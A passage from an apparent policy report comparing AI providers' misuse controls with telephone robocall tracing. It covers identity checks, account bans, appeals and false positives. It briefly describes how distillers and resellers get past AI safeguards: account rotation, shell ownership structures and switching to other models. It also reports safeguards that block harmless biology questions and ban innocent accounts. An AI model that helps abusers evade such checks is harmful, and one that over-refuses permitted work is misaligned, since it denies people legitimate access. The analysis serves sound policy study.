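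A provider can also make each day's use less valuable. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's safeguards hindered it, so it gave up and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. That could work, but a lawful customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

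When a provider bans a reseller's account, the reseller pays for the next one. The user who caused the ban may not even notice, and their *C* is close to zero. The reseller can spread the cost over hundreds of customers, most of whom just want cheap access. Uren therefore expects American efforts against this market to have little effect, and thinks penalties aimed at particular companies would be more promising. But he points out that in June the US government held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist because it didn't want to worsen relations with China.

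#### The same sum for telephone companies

The inequality also explains why removing a telephone company often isn't enough. A small company pays STI-GA at least $450 a year for the right to sign calls, and the FCC plans to charge $100 a year for an RMD filing. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company earns $2,000 a month from illegal calls. The FCC removed SK Teleco 14 months after the last traceback request that SK Teleco ignored. A company removed that slowly would earn $28,000 first, many times what a new company costs. If the FCC removed it within a week, it would earn about $470, less than the fees.

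The FCC has asked whether to require companies to provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The bank would vet the company before issuing the letter, and the FCC could collect fines from the bank. Owners who wanted to return under another name would need a new letter. Consumer groups support such a requirement to ensure that the companies are more than "hollow shell companies".

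The FCC also asks whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years. This would spare most established carriers the expense, but it would make an old company with a clean record worth buying. The dummy filings suggest that some people may already be preparing companies in advance.

### Would ownership checks find the shells?

AI and compute providers could ask corporate customers who owns and controls them, as banks do, which would help with customers who answer truthfully. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba would have to name Alibaba, and the provider could then decide whether to serve the subsidiary.

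Ownership checks would help less with a company designed to hide its owner. If five people each hold 20%, nobody reaches the usual 25% threshold for disclosure, and the provider learns only the name of the person in charge, who may be acting for somebody else. The provider also needs something to check the answers against, and in March 2025 the US Treasury dropped a requirement that American companies report their owners to a federal register.

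The firms that set up companies for other people are not a reliable safeguard either. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed thousands of these firms worldwide, posing as customers, some of whom looked like obvious risks for corruption or terrorism. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identification. Many countries have tightened their rules since, but the study measured what firms did rather than what the law required.

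Most of the accounts in the distillation cases would probably not have faced an ownership check. A provider can't afford to investigate the owners of every small customer, so it would set a threshold for checks. An operator with 25,000 accounts can keep each one below that threshold, as bank customers did with their cash transactions. Ownership checks also wouldn't stop someone from using a hacked account, because its real owner would pass.

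They seem most useful for large compute customers and for resellers, because there are fewer of them to check and each one matters more. A reseller such as the one Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would at least have to give a false answer. A provider that later found out could end the contract without proving misuse. To find out, it would probably need the kind of evidence that exposed One Owl, which was the same staff, IP addresses and customers under another name. The FCC is considering a tool that would check each new RMD filing for addresses, telephone numbers, managers and parent companies shared with filings it has removed. It has also asked how often such a tool would stop honest companies that happen to share an office or have similar names.

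## How many innocent customers are caught?

When abusers are rare, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, 1,000 of them abusers, and a test that catches 95% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The test flags 950 abusers and 9,999 innocent customers, so only about 9% of the customers it flags are abusers.

In general, if a share *π* of customers are abusers, and the test flags a share *s* of abusers and a share *f* of innocent customers, the share of flags that are right is

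*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Catching every abuser would barely improve the 9%, because the 9,999 mistakes would remain. Halving *f* would raise it to about 16%.

A second check helps much more, since it has to examine only the 10,949 flagged customers. The error rates in this table are illustrative.

| What happens after the first test | Abusers banned | Innocent customers banned | Share of bans that are right |
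|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| An equally accurate test that makes unrelated mistakes | 903 | 10 | 99% |
| A similar test that repeats a fifth of the first test's mistakes | 903 | 2,000 | 31% |
| A human reviewer who clears 98% of the innocent and 10% of the abusers | 855 | 200 | 81% |

The 99% probably can't be achieved, because if one program flags a toxicologist's questions, the next is likely to flag them too. Human review looks feasible here, since at ten minutes a case it would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

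Real tests usually examine individual conversations, and one customer can have hundreds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier (a program that sorts harmful text from harmless), and 94% of the high-priority ones. If mistakes were random, someone with 100 harmless conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A single flag therefore can't justify a ban, and the system sensibly gives each conversation a priority score for human review.

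An innocent customer can be refused an answer, lose an account, or never get access because they can't pass an identity check. These errors differ a lot in how much harm they do and how well anyone has measured them.

### Requests wrongly blocked

Wrongly blocked requests do the least harm, and providers knowingly accept many of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set the safeguards to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A weaker model answers the requests that trigger them.

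Individual users' experiences can differ greatly from the average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the model could significantly help someone build a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful biology can look alike. For instance, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Retraining the classifier in August cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

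In an informal test on seconds0.pages.dev in June, Fable blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but none on high-school mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Each subject had only 15 questions, so the block rates by subject are rough, but the pattern fits what Anthropic said it had done.

Narrower safeguards can make far fewer mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. That figure includes correct refusals, so the rate of mistaken refusals must be lower. An earlier version had increased refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%, according to Anthropic.

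Users can't object to a block they don't know about. At first, Anthropic limited some Fable requests without telling users, because hidden safeguards were quicker to build and could be narrower. In June it apologised and made those blocks visible (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Identity checks can reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests, but only for customers who can pass them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several models. OpenAI does the same for security work, though it warns that it may still flag legitimate research and temporarily limit access during a review.

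### Accounts wrongly banned

Anthropic publishes the best figures on bans.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversed, as a share of appeals | Reversed, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
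| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is the error rate. In the first half of 2026, about 96% of banned accounts drew no appeal. Some of their owners were guilty, and others may have given up or opened another account. Many of the accounts were probably fakes created in bulk, like those in the distillation campaigns. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself, and it doesn't say how many were still undecided when it counted.

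Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes created in bulk. If the 42,000 reversed bans were the only mistakes, 3% of the remaining 1.4 million bans were wrong. If customers who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the figure would be 11%, or about 150,000 accounts. To calculate an innocent customer's chance of being banned, we would also need to know how many innocent customers Anthropic has.

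More real customers probably lost their accounts between the last two periods, though Anthropic may also have become more willing to reverse its decisions. Bans grew about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, while the share of bans that were appealed stayed at about 3.5%. If nearly all the extra bans had hit fake accounts, one of these shares should have fallen: the share of bans appealed if the owners didn't bother to appeal, or the share of successful appeals if they did.

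The grounds for a ban have also widened. Anthropic's reports on late 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy. Its report on late 2025 and its 2026 report also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. A traveller or someone using a VPN, which hides a user's location, could plausibly break the country rule by accident.

At least some mistaken bans came in batches. In early 2026 Anthropic blocked outside programs that imitated its own coding tool to use cheap subscriptions. VentureBeat reported that an Anthropic employee admitted abuse filters had automatically banned some users by mistake and said the company was reversing those bans.

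#### Other companies' figures

OpenAI, Google and the large cloud companies don't appear to publish comparable worldwide totals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives numbers for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals.

European law does require some reporting. OpenAI publishes complaint data for the EU, but it counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai. Google's EU report breaks down orders from authorities by service, including Search, Maps and YouTube, but doesn't list Gemini or Google Cloud.

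Better data may come from Europe. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must undergo independent audits every year and give regulators data on request, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

So far, the evidence on OpenAI's mistaken suspensions consists of individual incidents. On 5 June 2026 the company said that an issue had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts, and it restored access within about five hours. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the status updates, does not give the number of users affected.

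In November many users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that the complaints came mostly from people who had resold credit, shared accounts or relayed access to others. Many of those bans may have been correct, but some people who said they had done none of this also lost their accounts. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, reports that one subscriber to the $200-a-month plan was told their account was linked to another closed account, denied ever having another account, and lost an appeal in about an hour. If the subscriber was telling the truth, OpenAI had linked two unrelated accounts. OpenAI hasn't explained the bans or said how many there were.

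机器之心 also describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product). OpenAI apologised and restored the account eleven days later.

#### Whole organisations

A mistake about one account can stop work at a whole company. On 17 April 2026 the head of a company called Belo complained that Anthropic had cut off more than 60 staff accounts. In its notice, Anthropic mentioned a breach of the usage policy but gave no details, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, apparently because the ban was a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). By then the case had attracted a lot of publicity, which may have helped.

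A forum user called alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, reports a similar case at an agricultural technology firm with about 70 users. A day and a half after the ban, the firm had received no reply to its appeal. Its separate API account kept working and Anthropic billed the firm for it, but the firm's administrators couldn't see their usage because the ban covered their email addresses. The writer wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban. Nobody has confirmed this story, and the firm may have broken a rule without the writer knowing.

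Group bans increase the harm in the base-rate example. If 100 of the 9,999 wrongly flagged customers were companies of Belo's size, about 6,000 people would lose access.

A few bad users can also get an honest app company into trouble, because Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of suspected abuse across their entire account. Members of a paused organisation can now request a review from their login screen, and banned individuals can usually still export their data. Anthropic admits that it is replying to appeals more slowly than normal.

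### People who can't pass an ID check

The World Bank estimated in 2021 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Most of them live in poorer countries, and many probably have little internet access, but some people in rich countries lack identity documents too. The University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement estimated from a 2023 survey that nearly 21 million adult US citizens had no current driving licence, and that about 2.6 million had no government photo ID. A provider that accepts passports and identity cards as well as licences, as Anthropic does, excludes far fewer Americans than one that accepts only licences.

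Customers who have an ID document can still fail an identity check. In 2024, Fatima and colleagues tested five commercial tools that compare a selfie with an ID photo, using 3,991 participants. Only two of the tools treated all demographic groups equally. One of the fairer tools rejected about 10.5% of genuine users. Another tool rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

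If a provider used a tool with that 10.5% error rate on all 10 million of its customers, about a million honest people would fail on their first attempt, roughly a hundred times as many as the abuse test wrongly flags. Most could presumably try again in better light or with another document, so the final number would be much smaller. But a provider that treated a failed check as a sign of fraud would harm many honest customers.

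Rules against abuse can also exclude people with valid documents. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person could prevent a freelancer with several small clients from verifying more than one of them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many people fail or abandon its identity checks. People who never get an account can't appear in appeal statistics, so this error is certainly the least measured of the three and may be the largest.

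### When the documents leak

Someone who passes the check still has to worry about what happens to the copy of their passport. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. Users had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age, so an appeal process can itself create records that thieves want.

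Telephone companies have had larger leaks. The Australian carrier Optus said that thieves took the personal details of up to 9.8 million current and former customers in a 2022 attack, including identity document numbers for about 2.1 million of them. Many of the documents had already expired. If Optus had deleted the numbers after checking them, there would have been far fewer to steal. The long retention period that the FCC has suggested for American carriers would create the same risk.

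AI providers can also lose customers' information through a supplier, even if they protect their own systems. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The stolen data didn't include identity documents.

### What happened with lawful calls

Carriers have faced a similar problem with call blocking. Robocalls made up less than 8% of the calls with a C in TransNexus' August data, so if a carrier had blocked every C call, more than 92% of the calls it blocked would not have been robocalls. Some of the robocalls would also have been lawful, such as pharmacy reminders.

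The FCC doesn't appear to publish a national count of lawful calls that carriers block or label by mistake, though its proposed scorecard may provide some figures.

Callers do have rights, however, because Congress told the FCC in the TRACED Act to provide them. A carrier that blocks calls must publish a single point of contact for complaints and may not charge for handling them. When it blocks a call because its software flagged the call as suspicious, it must send the caller's equipment a code indicating this. If a caller makes a credible complaint and the carrier finds it made a mistake, it must promptly stop blocking the number. Carriers may not block calls to 911 and must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency services.

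These rules focus on blocking and give less help to a business whose calls are labeled "Scam Likely". The phone still rings, but fewer people answer it. The companies that supply labels to the largest carriers run a free registry where businesses can list their numbers, though registering doesn't guarantee that their calls won't be mislabeled.

AI customers in the United States have no rights equivalent to those of a clinic whose appointment reminders a carrier blocks by mistake. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may notify" a user of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision after an appeal.

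#### The cost to small carriers

Small carriers bear a larger burden per customer. The US Commerce Department assumed that checking a cloud customer would cost $39 in staff time. If checking a telephone customer costs the same, a rural carrier with 500 customers would spend $19,500 to check them all once, even if none had ever placed an illegal call. A company with two technicians may also struggle to answer every traceback request within 24 hours, although the FCC allows extra time on nights and weekends.

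Honest customers of small carriers may suffer as well. Their calls are less likely to arrive signed, so software that scores unsigned calls as riskier will wrongly flag callers on old rural networks more often than callers in cities.

The FCC probably removed some honest companies from the Robocall Mitigation Database too, since many of those it removed had simply filed poor paperwork. But the FCC gave SK Teleco formal notice six months before removing it, while Belo's staff learned of their ban from an email afterwards.

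### The case for anonymity

Identity checks for everyone would make 10 million people prove who they are because of 1,000 abusers, and the published evasion cases suggest that the most capable abusers would get around the checks. Honest people would then bear most of the loss of privacy. They would lose more than telephone customers do, because a carrier knows which number someone called and when, but an AI provider may know that a woman asked how to leave a violent husband, or that an employee asked whether their company was breaking the law. In some countries, people could go to prison for asking about religion or sexuality.

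The records can do harm even if nobody misuses them. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. People seem to have stopped reading about lawful subjects because somebody might be watching. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets for similar reasons, but that protection limits governments and doesn't oblige a private company to serve anonymous customers.

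In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for users' content and 620 for other data. These numbers are very small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but they would probably rise if every account had a verified name.

I find this a strong objection to checking everyone, but there are ways to reduce the harm.<br>

**Companies can check only risky uses.** OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes basic safeguards for all users and extra vetting for certain security work. Anthropic also said it was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). This approach leaves most people alone, but it won't help trace most fraud, because writing a convincing romance scam doesn't require a risky capability. As ordinary models improve, companies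 may also extend the checks to more and more uses.

**An outside company could check the documents and pass on only a yes or no.** The AI provider would then hold no passports that could leak. Current arrangements don't go that far, since Anthropic can view documents through Persona's system. A yes alone also wouldn't stop one person from verifying a thousand accounts, so the verifier would have to add a code that stays the same for each person but means nothing to anyone else. For tracing, the verifier would also have to be able to link the code to a name, and reveal the name only under a court order.

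**Deleting records quickly** limits what a thief or a future government could take, but it also shortens the time in which a fraud victim can get a trace. Providers also can't always keep a promise to delete. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times was suing it over copyright. The order applied to new conversations until September. Providers could delete identity documents within days of checking them and keep only the result, which would have prevented much of the harm at Optus.

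**Providers should guarantee a human review.** EU law already gives users of many online services the right to complain about a ban, and the service can't leave the decision entirely to software. Users can also take some disputes to an independent body. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its decisions. This suggests that companies miss many of their own mistakes, but it is a poor measure of the overall error rate, because it includes cases that the platform lost by not sending the content and because people probably appeal when they have a good case.

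A right to review would not be very expensive. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 people working for six months.

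## Does tracing reduce the harm or move it elsewhere?

Customer checks and tracing take honest people's time, reduce their privacy and sometimes cause them to lose their accounts. These burdens are easier to justify if the measures reduce fraud than if they only move it elsewhere. The telephone companies' experience gives some evidence of both.

### The car-warranty calls

The most impressive success was against a campaign of recorded calls about car warranties. Between January and March 2021, a group of linked companies made about 5.19 billion of these calls to 550 million phones, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023). The group offered to extend listeners' existing warranties, but nobody involved could do so. It was looking for people who might buy vehicle service contracts, and sellers of those contracts paid it a commission.

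The FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to some carriers and ordered all US carriers to stop carrying the group's calls. *FCC Fines Robocall Company $300 Million Penalty* dates the order to July 2022 and describes it as the first of its kind. The calls fell by 80% within 24 hours, according to Rupy, and an FCC news release later reported a 99% fall.

Both percentages presumably compare the calls with those just before the order, not with early 2021. The ITG had given the FCC records of the campaign in December 2021, seven months before the order, and the group behind the calls had been operating since at least July 2018. A trace takes days, so something other than tracing must have caused most of the delay.

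It is also hard to say how much of the fall was due to tracing. The FCC learned from the records whose calls to stop, but the blocking probably caused the sudden drop. Ohio's attorney general also sued the group in coordination with the FCC. Two of the organisers had been under court bans on telemarketing since 2013 and 2017, so identifying them had not been enough to stop them.

According to Rupy, robocalls about holidays and timeshares fell by 50% in 2017 after FCC enforcement, and illegal health insurance robocalls fell by 60% in 2019 after action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Both declines came before the TRACED Act and the 24-hour deadline for traceback requests, which suggests that enforcement can work without the present system.

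### Why the totals disagree

The overall trend in robocalls depends on which calls people count. Many of the figures come from YouMail, a call-blocking company that estimates national totals from calls to its own users. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives YouMail's totals for all robocalls. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report by Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, uses YouMail's narrower count of scam and telemarketing calls. The industry prefers to count only scams, as USTelecom does in *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud*.

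| Source | Calls counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| USTelecom | Scam robocalls | Down over 80% from the peak |
| Bercu | Scam robocalls | In 2025, about 50% below March 2021 |
| Telecompetitor | All robocalls | 52.8 billion in 2024, 52.5 billion in 2025 |
| Murray and colleagues | Scam and telemarketing robocalls | 2.14 billion a month in 2024, 2.56 billion a month in January–September 2025 |

These figures can all be roughly right. About 43% of robocalls in 2025 were neither scams nor telemarketing, but calls such as payment reminders. Telemarketing can also grow while scams shrink. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, told Murray and colleagues that unwanted calls fell until late 2023 and then rose, partly because telemarketers realised that enforcement mostly targeted fraud.

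The two industry figures for scam calls are harder to reconcile, especially since Bercu works for USTelecom. Bercu's 50% seems the safer figure because he names YouMail as his source and dates the peak, while USTelecom does neither.

Murray and colleagues partly blame phone companies for the rise. Only 44% of registered companies said in 2025 that they had fully installed call signing, down from 47% in 2024. But the FCC had just introduced a $10,000 penalty for false filings, so some companies may have started reporting honestly.

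Definitions can also change from one month to the next. In May 2026, telemarketing and scam calls appeared to fall by 24%, or about 600 million, while notifications rose by 48%. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) attributes the shift to a new way of classifying calls. Many lawful callers now spread their calls over thousands of numbers, as scammers do, so YouMail gives that practice less weight when classifying calls.

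The number of robocalls has fallen somewhat since 2025. Americans received 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). But July was the busiest month in a year.

### Fewer scam calls, larger losses

Losses can grow while scam calls decline. For example, a scammer might make a million recorded calls and cheat ten people out of $500 each, for a total of $5,000. If the same scammer then makes 1,000 live calls using stolen bank details and cheats ten people out of $4,000 each, the number of calls falls by 99.9% but losses rise to $40,000.

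The example is invented, but $4,000 is close to the real average. Victims of scam calls lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026). Murray and colleagues put the average at $3,690 for the first half of 2025, when total losses to phone scams were 16% higher than a year earlier.

Reported losses to all types of fraud rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*. Better reporting may explain part of this 27% increase, because the number of reports also rose by about 15%. Most victims never complain to the government, so the true losses are much larger. Rupy cites a Gallup survey estimate of about $68 billion for 2025.

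Commsrisk argues that reducing calls doesn't reduce losses, but the figures it uses, from the investigator Tom Walker, cover two different periods. Unwanted calls fell by 62% between July 2021 and December 2023, and reported losses to phone fraud rose by 91% between December 2023 and September 2025. By YouMail's count, unwanted calls were rising again during the second period, so the figures don't show losses growing while calls fell.

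### Where the scammers went

Bercu told Congress that fraud had "shifted" to live calls aimed at chosen victims. The Industry Traceback Group traced 521 such calls in 2022, 607 in 2023 and 1,408 in 2024. The increase is partly because the group now looks for these calls specifically, which it didn't do a few years earlier. Commsrisk reports that complaints to the FTC about live calls have barely changed in six years. Live calls may therefore make up a larger share of the problem mainly because there are fewer scam robocalls.

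Some callers moved to SIM boxes, which use ordinary mobile lines. To a carrier, the calls appear to come from thousands of customers rather than one very busy one, and they can avoid signature checks. The ITG traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes under a special initiative, but it warns that this number reflects which calls it chose to trace, not how common the devices are.

This move at least made scammers' work harder. A SIM box costs more to run than internet calling and usually needs somebody in the United States to look after it, so the police can arrest someone even if the callers are abroad. In March 2025 USTelecom said that a joint task force with the mobile carriers had already reduced these calls, though it gave no figures.

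Scam texts grew much faster. Murray and colleagues report that they nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, to an estimated 19.2 billion a month. The company that produced the estimate has since changed hands and stopped updating it. In 2025, text was the most common method of first contact among fraud reports that specified one, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

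Scams that start on social media and messaging apps now account for the largest reported losses. The FTC, which counts WhatsApp as social media, reports that losses in this category rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025. Among people who reported losing money in 2025, 28% said the scam began on social media and 11% said it began with a phone call.

This growth should not all be counted as displaced phone fraud. More than half of the $2.1 billion went to investment scams, and the most common complaint was about goods people had ordered from an advertisement. Both are quite different from a recorded call about a car warranty, and many of the people behind them may never have run a phone scam.

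### How often a trace leads to punishment

In 2024 neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any fines under the main federal law on robocalls and spoofing. The car-warranty group never replied to the proposed fine of almost $300 million, and the FCC referred the unpaid debt to the Justice Department in September 2023. The FCC has referred ten unpaid fines since 2018, most recently Steve Kramer's for the fake Biden calls. These figures exclude Lingo Telecom's settlement because it concerned the rules on call signing.

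Commsrisk says the FCC referred only one robocall crime to the Attorney General in 2024. That referral appears to be for Kramer's unpaid fine, which is debt collection rather than a new prosecution. The FCC separately reports coordinating with the Justice Department on eight matters, in which callers impersonated banks, charities, the police and others.

Eight is very few compared with the 5,014 traces that year, though one case can rely on many traces, and the FTC and the states also bring cases. The ITG received 330 subpoenas and similar demands in 2024, up from 198 in 2023, and more than 800 of its traces began with a request from law enforcement. The number of traces that contributed to a conviction would be more useful than any of these figures, but nobody appears to publish it. Bercu wants more prosecutions because most of the callers his group identifies are criminals whom fines don't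 deter.

The ITG could test whether tracing reduces calls without further enforcement. It can't trace every campaign it hears about, so it could take 200 similar ones, trace a random half immediately and trace the rest two weeks later. If tracing works, calls from the first half should fall sooner.

To separate the effect of tracing from that of blocking, researchers would also need to know how many calls the scammers attempted. Blocking stops calls from getting through, but the scammer may keep trying. If a provider disconnects the customer after a trace, the attempts through that account stop too. Successfully prosecuting a scam group should also reduce its texts and social media scams. Researchers could look for displacement by checking whether the same scripts, callback numbers and bank accounts reappeared elsewhere.

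### What AI abusers could use instead

Someone who wants to avoid checks at a large American AI provider could run an open-weight model privately, use a provider in another country, or rent chips from a company that the rules don't cover. The appeal of these options depends mainly on how good the alternative models are.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest public closed models by some months. A year earlier, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months, but the gap may vary widely between tasks. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's test of finding vulnerabilities, but Zhipu still thought Fable's hacking skills were worth trying to copy, which suggests that its own models were behind.

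Some misuse already relies on open-weight models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child-abuse images from the internet, found that offenders were making such images with openly available models on their own computers. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and found that one used the open-weight model Mixtral and the other used Grok, a closed model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba.

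Other abusers still choose closed models, like the romance scammers in Cambodia who used ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is convenient and cheap, and they may have had little reason to look for anything else, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would do if OpenAI asked for a passport.

People who use open-weight models can sometimes be traced. The malware in Ukraine contacted Qwen through Hugging Face, which had account records that an investigator could request. The largest open-weight models also need several data-centre chips, so most individuals would have to rent a server or use a hosting company, and either business would have their payment details. But customers this small fall below Egan and Heim's threshold and outside the November 2026 export rule. Smaller models can also run on a good home computer, so their users may not need either business.

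Foreign providers may know their customers quite well, and Chinese providers should, under China's real-name rules. But an American fraud victim has no established way to ask a Chinese AI company for its logs, and the US government can't order the company to reply within 24 hours.

Displacing scammers could therefore help investigators less in AI than it did in telephony. Moving to SIM boxes raised scammers' costs and put an accomplice within reach of the police. A scammer who moves to a private model may pay little more and leaves fewer records. OpenAI was able to read the Cambodian group's requests and describe how the scam worked, but nobody could have done that if the group had run a model on its own machine. For misuse of this kind, a provider might learn more by monitoring suspicious accounts for a while than by demanding documents and driving the customers away.

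### Which misuse would checks delay?

Small open-weight models can already write messages that are fluent and convincing enough for romance scams and email fraud. Identity checks would mostly move this misuse to those models, though some careless or lazy scammers would probably stay and get caught. The shift is even clearer for child-abuse images, since many of the people who make them have already left the services that could check their identities.

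Ordinary hacking is similar. Weaker models could reproduce the attack that Amazon's researchers got from Fable, so checks on Fable alone would have delayed an attacker only by the time needed to switch tools, probably days rather than months.

Checks are more useful when only the strongest models can do the job, as with finding new flaws in well-defended software. The checks can then delay an attacker until another available model catches up. If that takes six months, the delay is long enough for defenders with early access who need four months to find and repair the most serious flaws. If they need a year, attackers have six months to exploit the flaws that remain. An attacker who gets in through a stolen account after two months is delayed by only those two months, which is why the security of approved customers' accounts matters so much.

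Biological weapons are harder to judge. A delay of a few months would do little for defences such as new vaccines, which can take years to develop and distribute. It would still shorten the time in which a dangerous person could get help, and the provider might notice a worrying request that nobody would see if the model ran on a private machine. But checks on the strongest general models would not cover specialised biological models.

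Checks have the best chance of reducing misuse when the misuse is distillation, because the abuser wants the answers of one particular model. When Zhipu couldn't copy Fable, it turned to other models. Their answers were presumably worse training data, so Zhipu probably gained less even though the misuse moved.

Stopping distillation could also make the other checks more effective. If companies use closed models' answers to improve open-weight ones, each successful campaign lets scammers and hackers get similar abilities sooner, and without an account. How much sooner is uncertain, because a company can learn a great deal from another model's answers but also needs its own researchers, data and chips. People dispute how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3 for the same reason.

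## How closely does an AI provider resemble a telephone carrier?

A telephone carrier transmits whatever the caller says, usually without knowing what was said. A model provider's computers generate the answer to each request, so the provider can learn much more about what a customer is doing. A compute provider generally can't see its customers' work, so it resembles a carrier more closely than a model provider does.

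In this table, "easier" and "harder" mean compared with tracing a phone call.

| Feature | Telephone carriers | Model providers | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Thousands | Few leaders, many resellers: easier only for direct customers | Few large clouds, many small firms: easier only for direct customers |
| Access to content | Very little | Usually full: easier | Usually none: no easier |
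| Identifier the victim has | Number and time of call | Usually none: harder | Sometimes an IP address: about the same |
| Duty to serve others | Strong | Weak: easier | Weak: easier |
| Who profits from abuse | Carriers near the caller | Mostly resellers: easier for direct customers | The provider itself: about the same |
| Type of harm | Many small frauds | Small frauds, but also single serious uses: harder | Small frauds, but also single serious uses: harder |
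| Can a regulator disconnect the company? | Yes | No: harder | No: harder |

### What makes AI tracing easier or harder

A telephone trace could involve any of the roughly 11,000 companies in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Far fewer companies run the leading AI models or the largest clouds, which should make tracing easier, but resellers undo much of this advantage. Someone who buys access through two resellers is about as hard to reach as a caller behind two small carriers, and no public register lists the resellers.

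Carriers can't normally listen to calls, so somebody else has to tell them that a call was a scam. A model provider can look for abuse in the requests themselves, before anyone complains. It loses this advantage with customers whose text it doesn't keep.

Tracing also depends on the victim's evidence. A phone number and a time are enough to start a telephone trace, while a scam email rarely shows which model wrote it. Rented servers can be easier to trace. If an attacker connects to a company's network from a rented server, the company's logs show the server's IP address, and public registers show who holds that address, so the investigator knows which provider to ask. The logs won't show the server's address if the attacker only used the server to run a model and sent the results by another route.

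Traditional telephone companies are common carriers, so they must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and need a legal basis for blocking calls. AI companies can turn away customers for almost any reason. A model provider could therefore require its resellers to answer tracing requests within 24 hours or lose access, without waiting for a new law. This freedom also leaves wrongly banned AI customers with few rights.

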